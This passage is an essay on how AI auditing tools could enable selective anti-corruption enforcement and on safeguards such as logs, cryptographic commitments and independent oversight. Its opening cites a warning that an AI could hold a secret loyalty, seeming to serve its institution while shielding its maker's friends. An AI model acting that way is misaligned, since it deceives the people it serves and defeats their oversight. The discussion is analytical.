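A company that sells auditing software to the government may have a better opportunity to shield its friends from scrutiny. Forethought warns that AI could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. An auditing tool with such a loyalty could overlook its maker's friends and report everyone else accurately, so officials who checked its alerts would find them correct. Forethought's 2025 report said that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent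 AI system without anyone noticing, but that more capable AI would make this much easier.

When a company and a government run a system together, each can blame the other. Sania and colleagues found that systems that are split among several organisations can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for them.

### Would more capacity make enforcement fairer?

Jackson's warning assumed that enforcers lack the resources to pursue every offender. If AI removes that limit, an enforcer can treat all offenders alike, and one who spares his allies can no longer blame a small budget. In a country with honest leaders and shared control of appointments, automated audits could remove corrupt officials from both sides and leave the balance of power unchanged.

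But a party with extra capacity doesn't have to use it evenly. It can also still use the budget excuse unless outsiders know that the ally is guilty, and in the hypothetical case only the party has the audit results.

Court capacity would also still limit the enforcer. If judges could still hear only 20 cases, he could try only half of the 40 offenders the audits had proven guilty. He could try 20 rivals, fill their posts with supporters to reach 70, and tell the other ten guilty rivals what he had found. If they changed sides, he would have 80 supporters, as many as with unlimited trials.

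Full enforcement would also be hard for any government, because it would empty 60 of the 100 posts. The government would probably forgive some offences, and it could choose the ones its own side tends to commit. If ruling-party mayors mostly gave jobs to relatives and opposition mayors mostly took cash, an amnesty for nepotism would protect the ruling party without naming anyone.

### Journalists with the same software

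Automated investigation software is spreading widely, whereas the hypothetical assumes that only one party has it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that anyone can download, cost 14 cents per workpaper, which a local newspaper or an opposition party could afford. Its workpapers passed 88% of the individual checks, although only a third passed every check.

Citizens have used simpler tools for years. Köbis and colleagues describe a Ukrainian website, Dozorro, that uses AI to flag public contracts with a high risk of corruption. In Brazil, a program called Rosie checked politicians' expense claims and posted the suspicious ones on Twitter for people to investigate. Citizens could use tools like these to find loyalists' offences that the enforcer ignores.

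Outside investigators have trouble getting the data. Rosie could check expense claims because Brazil publishes them, but a journalist can't look up a minister's bank transfers. Köbis and colleagues note that governments and companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. Cryptocurrency is an unusual exception, and the agent in Fu and colleagues' tests searched transfers that anyone can read. An opposition with good software can match the government's search of public records like these. But when records are private, the controlling party's advantage comes from its access to the data, and better software for everyone else does little to reduce it.

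Journalists can't bring charges. If a newspaper proves that a loyalist took bribes, the enforcer can still decline to prosecute, though voters may then punish their party. Citizens' projects can also lose momentum. A Nigerian system let truckers report demands for bribes at checkpoints, but its website had disappeared by 2022.

### The records that software keeps

A prosecutor may never record the reasons for choosing a target, but software can log every search. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* notes that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than instructing a person. Keeping such records is technically easy. Fu and colleagues kept every query their agent made and every response it received, even after the agent shortened its own working notes to save space. A similar log could show whether software flagged Lisa Cook before anyone searched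 for her name, which is still an open question in her case.

Such a log could give defendants better evidence than they have had in most selective-prosecution cases, but only if someone independent can read it. The DOGE audit is discouraging here. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that the auditors spent 18 months on it. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer their questions. A lawyer for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed their authority to do an audit requested by a committee's senior opposition member. Three other agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO says the law gives it a right to the records, but it ended the audit without them.

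The agencies may have had reasons unrelated to hiding misconduct, such as protecting their position in court, but the effect on outsiders is the same. If Congress's auditors can't find out who had access to a payroll system, a defendant has little chance of learning who searched for his name.

The explanations that an AI writes for its decisions are less useful than the logs. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) warns organisations not to treat an AI investigator's written reasons as a sign that its decision was good. When accountability is selective, the decision to accuse a rival may well be sound and the reasons accurate. But the reasons would explain why the evidence pointed to him, not why the software examined him, and there would be no explanation for an ally whom nobody examined.

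### When the software is wrong

AI investigators make mistakes, and an enforcer who goes to court without checking their results may accuse innocent people and lose both cases and public support. In three of the 24 cases in Fu and colleagues' tests, most of the transfers the agent submitted did not match the researchers' labels. In one of those cases, only 49 of the 648 transfers it submitted matched. Köbis and colleagues warn that wrongful accusations could make the public distrust the tools, and that people may suspect tampering if the software misses obvious corruption.

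Nobody knows how often this would happen in real investigations, partly because developers don't always test for it. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system for investigating credit-card fraud. Its developers tested it on 500 investigations but did not measure whether its stated confidence was justified or how well it withstood attempts to deceive it.

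Errors are a serious obstacle for an enforcer who automates everything, but much less so for one who uses AI to find leads and has a few trusted people review the ones he wants to use. Reading 30 files about rivals takes far less labour than searching the records of 100 office-holders. The reviewers could still refuse or leak, but he needs far fewer people than a manual search would require and can choose them for their loyalty.

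Some false accusations also do harm before anyone discovers the mistake. Köbis and colleagues point out that a corruption accusation can permanently damage an innocent person's reputation. Arvind Kejriwal had left office long before a judge discharged him. Honest courts limit how far an enforcer can go with false charges, but clearing a candidate after an election doesn't change the result.

The software's mistakes can even be useful to the enforcer, because they give him an excuse for protecting allies. Suppose the software flags 40 loyalists and 40 rivals, and 30 people in each group are guilty. The enforcer checks the alerts about rivals carefully and charges the 30 who are guilty, but he dismisses all 40 alerts about loyalists as false alarms. Each dismissal is believable, because everyone knows the software makes mistakes. An outsider who knew that a quarter of the alerts were wrong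 would expect ten false alarms among the loyalists, not 40. But only the enforcer knows the error rate and how many alerts he dismissed.

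## Safeguards on who chooses the targets

Most legal protections for defendants begin after an enforcer has chosen whom to pursue. Safeguards against selective accountability have to work earlier and cover the cases enforcers drop as well as the ones they bring.

### Detection, selection and charging in different hands

A country can have one body look for possible offences, a second decide which to investigate and a third decide whom to charge. A president who wants to prosecute a rival then needs all three to cooperate.

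The same arrangement makes it easier to protect an ally, because any one of the three bodies can stop a case. Suppose a president has a one in five chance of controlling each body, and the chances are independent. He controls all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³), so he can rarely force a partisan case through. But about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) he controls at least one, which is enough to stop a case against an ally.

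If each body could bring a case alone, the odds would be reversed, and a president could seldom protect a friend but could attack a rival about half the time. It therefore makes sense to let several bodies start a case and have an independent court decide it. In practice, the chances of controlling each body are not independent, since a president who appoints the head of one often appoints the others.

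### Ukraine's law of July 2025

Ukraine's prosecutor general once controlled all criminal charges. After the 2014 revolution, the country created a second route to trial for senior officials. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates them, the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) brings the charges, and a separate court hears the cases.

On 22 July 2025 parliament voted 263 to 13 to put both agencies under the prosecutor general, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day. According to OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research centre, the law let the prosecutor general read every NABU file and share it with any other prosecutor. He could also give the detectives binding orders, and move a case to another agency if they disobeyed. The prosecutor general at the time, Ruslan Kravchenko, was reputed to be close to the president's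 office.

Zelensky said the law was needed to fight Russian infiltration. The day before the vote, the security service (SBU) had searched the agencies' premises and accused a NABU detective of leaking secrets to Russian intelligence. A spy in the bureau would be serious in wartime, but removing one doesn't require giving the prosecutor general every file. The timing suggests another motive. In June NABU had charged a deputy prime minister who was a close friend of the Zelensky family, and Ukrainian media reported it was planning to charge one of the president's closest aides.

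Protests began in Ukraine's largest cities that day. The European Union warned that Ukraine could lose loans, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it might withhold $4.8 billion. On 31 July parliament reversed most of the law by 331 votes to none. In its follow-up analysis, OSW explains that the prosecutor general can now take a case from NABU only if something like war damage stops the bureau from working. NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, said the prosecutor general could no longer see the bureau's case materials, including information about whistleblowers, according to Ukrinform's *Law restoring NABU-SAPO independence eliminates prosecutor general's interference*. But The Kyiv Independent points out that the original law had also ended the independence of ordinary prosecutors, and that parliament did not restore it.

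The reversal mattered in September 2026, when NABU and SAPO investigated an alleged racket in the prosecutor general's office that protected scam call centres. Under the original July law, Prosecutor General Kravchenko could have read the file on his own office and ordered the detectives to stop. The agencies charged a prosecutor described as Kravchenko's confidant, and investigators searched Kravchenko's office. Kravchenko resigned. On 14 September he announced charges against Kryvonos and left the country. Sukhov (2026) reports in *Disgraced top prosecutor’s attack on anti-corruption bodies may trigger a political crisis* that Kravchenko's office later described the charges as both "not true" and "canceled".

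The agencies still face other pressure. Katola (2026) reports in *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition* that a coalition of watchdog groups has listed NABU staff whom the authorities suspended, charged or detained. Kravchenko's replacement is only an acting prosecutor general. Sukhov (2026), in *Ukraine's prosecution service gets a low-profile boss amid high-profile scandals*, quotes an opposition lawmaker who thinks this suits Zelensky because an acting official depends on the president, not parliament.

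In November 2026 the heads of NABU and SAPO told journalists that they faced a "coordinated media attack" after their cases reached senior law enforcement officials (Denisova (2026), in *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*). They named the SBU as one of the main sources of pressure on their staff. Zelensky replied that he was trying to support the agencies but could not interfere because they are independent (Denisova (2026), in *Zelensky says he holds no power over agencies pressuring Ukraine's anti-corruption institutions*). NABU is indeed independent of the president, but his reply largely misses the complaint because the SBU answers to him.

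NABU's independence from the president doesn't guarantee that it chooses its targets fairly. Several officials under investigation accuse it of trying to influence peace talks with Russia. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but independent investigators and judges can have political aims of their own. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, found that the judge in Lula's case was politically motivated.

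### A duty to prosecute

Some countries try to remove the choice of whom to prosecute. Section 152 of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to act on every prosecutable offence if there are sufficient factual indications of it. Article 112 of Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings, and Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, not the government. A prosecutor under such a duty needs a legal reason to leave a guilty ally alone, and in Italy also needs a judge's approval to close the case.

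The German rule has large exceptions. Prosecutors may drop minor cases, and with a court's consent they can end somewhat more serious ones in return for a payment. In 2001 a breach-of-trust case against the former chancellor Helmut Kohl, over secret donations to his party, ended this way after he agreed to pay 300,000 marks. His opponents governed the state where prosecutors handled the case, so the decision is unlikely to have been a favour to an ally. But it shows that prosecutors can have considerable discretion even under a duty to prosecute. Germany's justice ministers have also had the power to instruct prosecutors in individual cases. For that reason, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that German prosecutors were not independent enough to issue European arrest warrants.

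A prosecutor also keeps discretion over the order of cases. In the earlier example of 30 guilty rivals and 30 guilty loyalists, suppose he opens a file on all 60 but can finish only 20 cases a year. If he starts with the rivals, he will have convicted 20 rivals and no loyalists after one year, perhaps just before an election. If the time limit for prosecution runs out after two years, he will have convicted all 30 rivals and 10 loyalists, and the other 20 loyalists will go free even though he never declined to prosecute them.

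A 2021 Italian law requires prosecutors' offices to set their priorities by transparent criteria, within general guidelines from parliament. This makes it harder for a prosecutor to favour friends, but the parliamentary majority can decide which offences come first. Drawing lots for the order of similar cases would leave less room for discretion.

A duty to prosecute has no effect if nobody looks for the offence. An agency that never audits an ally has no "factual indications" to act on. AI auditing could strengthen the duty, because software that checks everyone would produce dated alerts about allies too. Prosecutors who didn't open a case would then have to explain why the alert was not enough.

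### Committing to a rule before the draw

A tax agency, like Brazil's auditors, has a good reason to keep its selection rule secret. But secrecy also lets a corrupt agency choose a person first, guess what his tax return will contain, and write a rule that catches him. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how two cryptographic tools can prevent this without publishing the rule.

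A commitment lets an agency keep a document secret and later prove that it hasn't changed it. Software turns the document into a short code, which the agency publishes. Nobody can learn anything about the document from the code, and it is practically impossible to find a different document that matches it. The agency can later reveal the document along with a key, and anyone can then check that the document is the original.

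A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For example, two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either learning how much the other has.

For audits, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The agency writes its selection rule as software. It publishes a commitment to the rule and another to a random number of its own.
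2. It fixes the list of people and the data on each of them, and publishes commitments to those.
3. Someone outside the agency supplies a second random number, for instance from a public draw. The software combines the two numbers with each person's identity number to make a seed, from which it calculates that person's random value.
4. The software applies the rule to everyone, and the agency publishes a commitment to each result.
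5. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, data and seed it committed to really do produce those results.
6. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

The outside number has to come after the commitments. Otherwise, the agency could try many rules or random numbers and keep the combination that picks the people it wants. Kroll and colleagues also warn that an agency can cheat by reordering its decisions so that a friend gets a favourable random value. Tying each value to a fixed identity number makes this much harder.

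Their main example is the US lottery that grants up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and programming errors produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. The State Department can't publish the applications because they are private, but it could prove that it drew the winners correctly.

### A small audit

Suppose an anti-corruption agency has to choose which of six mayors to audit. Its secret rule gives each mayor up to ten points for signs of corruption, adds a random value from zero to nine, and selects everyone with a total of at least 12.

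| Mayor | Side | Points | Random value | Total | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rival | 8 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
| B | Loyalist | 7 | 6 | 13 | Yes |
| C | Rival | 9 | 1 | 10 | No |
| D | Loyalist | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| E | Rival | 3 | 9 | 12 | Yes |
| F | Loyalist | 6 | 2 | 8 | No |

The agency would like to spare B and audit C instead. To do so, it would have to change their points, their random values or the threshold, but it committed to the rule and the data before it knew the draw. If it changed any of them, it could not produce a valid proof. The public can check the proof without learning anyone's points, and the mayors can't use the rule to work out how much they could safely steal.

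But the agency could have protected B earlier by leaving him off the list, and the proof for the other five mayors would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the people in a draw are the right ones. For mayors, this is easy to check because their names are public, but the data on them is harder to check. If B's seven points depend on bank records that the agency never requests, he gets none of those points and his total is six. The proof shows only that the agency applied its rule correctly to the data it had.

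The agency can also choose which offences count. Suppose, as before, that loyalist mayors mostly give jobs to relatives and rival mayors mostly take cash. If the rule gives points only for unexplained cash, a loyalist who has filled the town hall with relatives gets none. Because the random value is never more than nine, he can't reach 12, however many times the agency repeats the draw.

The secret rule could add points for belonging to the opposition. A commitment would stop the agency from changing that rule but would not make it fair. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an agency could prove that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender were different. It could do the same for party membership. That proof would rule out points for party membership but not points for running a large city, which might have nearly the same effect if the opposition governs most large cities.

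In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Kim replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie outside the code. One such cause is biased data on past punishments, as with Brazil's risk scores. U4's *Government by AI* (2025) also warns about this problem. An agency could commit to a model trained on such data and prove that it had applied the model exactly, and its choice of targets could still be biased.

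The scheme also does not stop the agency from opening a case against C on an anonymous tip, or from spending three months on A's accounts and an afternoon on B's. A law could limit this by requiring the agency to justify any investigation that did not come from the draw, and by having someone outside the agency compare how thorough the audits were.

### Logs and the people who read them

A log can cover some of the decisions that the draw leaves out. It should record who searched for whom, when, which files they opened and what reason they gave. It should also list every alert that someone closed without opening a case, since sparing people is as much a part of selective accountability as charging them. Officials may hesitate to search for a rival if they know that a stranger will read the log.

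An ordinary log is a computer file, so an administrator could edit it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a way of keeping records that prevents back-dating and lets the public check them against secret rules without seeing their contents. *AUDIT* describes a similar system for secret surveillance orders, in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done. They prove that their actions were consistent and calculate overall statistics without revealing individual cases. Such a system could show that a judge approved every search, but not whether the judge should have.

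The reader of the log must not depend on the enforcer for money or a job. The US housing agency, for example, moved to cut most of its watchdog's funding during a dispute over access to records. A safer arrangement would give the watchdog's head a single long term, allow only a court to dismiss them, and have the legislature set the budget several years ahead. But a party with a large enough majority can change those rules too, and the change can be quick, as when Ukraine's parliament passed its July 2025 law in a single day.

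A watchdog can't reinvestigate every closed alert, so it would have to check a sample, and the enforcer must not choose that sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, offer a method that would suit this, though they designed it mainly for checking private datasets. The data holder registers a commitment to every item with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that no single party controls produces a random value that determines which items the holder must reveal.

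Suppose an enforcer has closed 1,000 alerts, including ten valid ones about allies, and a watchdog examines 100 of the 1,000 at random. Karamuk and colleagues' formula gives about a 65% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten. The chance rises to over 99% if the enforcer has closed 50 valid alerts about allies, and falls to 10% if it has closed only one. Random checks are therefore likely to catch widespread favouritism but likely to miss a single favour, even an important one such as closing an alert about the president's brother.

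The enforcer could also cheat by drawing several samples in secret and showing the watchdog the most favorable one. An enforcer who had hidden ten alerts would escape detection 88% of the time with five samples, compared with 35% with one. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having both sides agree on a name for the audit in advance. The servers then accept only one commitment under that name.

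Even a perfect log can't show everything about how targets were chosen. It doesn't record a conversation in a corridor, and an official can avoid typing a rival's name by searching for all mayors of cities with more than two million people when the rival is the only one. A log also doesn't record searches that nobody made, so a watchdog would need the power to run the same search on the ruling party's officials.

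### The same tools for courts, opponents and journalists

Outsiders need the enforcer's data as well as its software. Ukraine already publishes the bidders and prices for its public contracts on Prozorro, its online tendering platform. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, trained the software behind the contract-checking website Dozorro on 3,500 tenders that experts had labelled as risky or not (Ceva and Jiménez, 2022, *Automating anticorruption?*). Anyone with the data could build another such tool, so a government that controlled one could not control the results of them all.

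U4's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* describes how AI in Czechia combines data on political finance and company ownership to find long chains of political connections. Satellite images may be even more useful, because a government can't easily withhold them. In Brazil they helped show that deforestation rose by a further 8% to 10% in election years when the mayor was running again, which suggests that officials were sparing offenders in return for votes. The images show deforestation whether or not anyone was prosecuted, so they measure the offence independently of the enforcer.

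A judge could order an agency to repeat the search it ran on a defendant for every official of the same rank, and to report only how many suspicious results it found in each political party. This would give the defendant some of the evidence that *Armstrong* requires and that defendants usually can't get. Because AI would do the search, the government would also find it harder to argue that the request takes up too much of its prosecutors' time.

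Wider access reduces privacy. It is reasonable to publish contracts and company ownership, but tax returns, bank transfers and travel records reveal illnesses, affairs and debts that should stay private. Everyone who can read these records could leak them or use them for blackmail. An opposition party with full access could compile files on the government's officials, just as Kuchma's men did on Ukraine's elite. Companies could also misuse access. U4 imagines a procurement chatbot connected to court records, which a clever competitor could question to learn about investigations into its rivals.

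One compromise is to publish contracts, ownership records and officials' asset declarations, and to let only auditors and courts see the rest. The system should also record who views the records. Norway publishes taxpayers' income and wealth, and searches fell sharply after 2014, when people became able to find out who had looked them up. But the enforcer could exploit the compromise by classifying embarrassing records as private, so someone else, such as a court, would have to decide which records are public.

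### The Dutch SyRI judgment

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. SyRI combined records from several government agencies about the people in a chosen area and flagged some of them for further investigation. The authorities had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods, and they would not reveal the risk model or its indicators.

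Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued over SyRI. The court accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do so. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The system intruded on many people's privacy and was not transparent enough for anyone to verify how it worked. The government said SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the court had no way to check this or to rule out discrimination against poor people and migrants.

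This approach avoids the difficulty in *Armstrong*, because the claimants did not have to find a fraudster in a rich neighbourhood whom the government had spared. The state lost because it could not show that its selection was fair. However, the judgment is about linking many people's data under a particular law, so an enforcer could still choose a neighbourhood by hand, or investigate one rival on the basis of a real suspicion. A government can also pass a better-drafted law. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved new rules for sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

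### The EU AI Act and other rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some law enforcement software as high-risk, including AI that assesses how reliable evidence is and AI that profiles people during criminal investigations. Developers must document how such a system works, test its accuracy and make sure it keeps logs automatically. Authorities must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must have people oversee it.

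These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, whether a person will commit a crime.

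Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help with selective accountability, because EU law treats political opinions as sensitive data, and a developer who can't use that data has trouble finding out whether a tool flags one party's members more often than another's.

The Act leaves enforcers a lot of discretion. Its preamble says that software for administrative work by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI, although a tax audit is one of the easiest ways to start a case against a rival. Systems used only for national security are exempt. The public can't see the register entries for law enforcement systems, and the agency that uses a system normally keeps the logs. It must keep them for at least six months, but a corruption case can take years. The Act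 regulates the software and how officials use it, so an official who ignores a correct alert about an ally may not have broken any of its rules.

Other laws regulate what investigators can do with a score. Ceva and Jiménez report that Brazilian law did not allow investigations based on scores from the comptroller's tool for rating officials. This stops an enforcer from using a high score as his excuse to investigate, but he can still look at the score in private and then search for evidence he is allowed to use.

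The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires the states that join it to set up independent oversight. In *Identifying and Outlining the Governing Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Qerimi proposes building on the treaty with principles specific to anti-corruption work, partly because governments could use AI to target people "under the guise of anti-corruption". The treaty lets each state decide what form the oversight takes, so a ruling party could still try to fill the oversight body with its own supporters.
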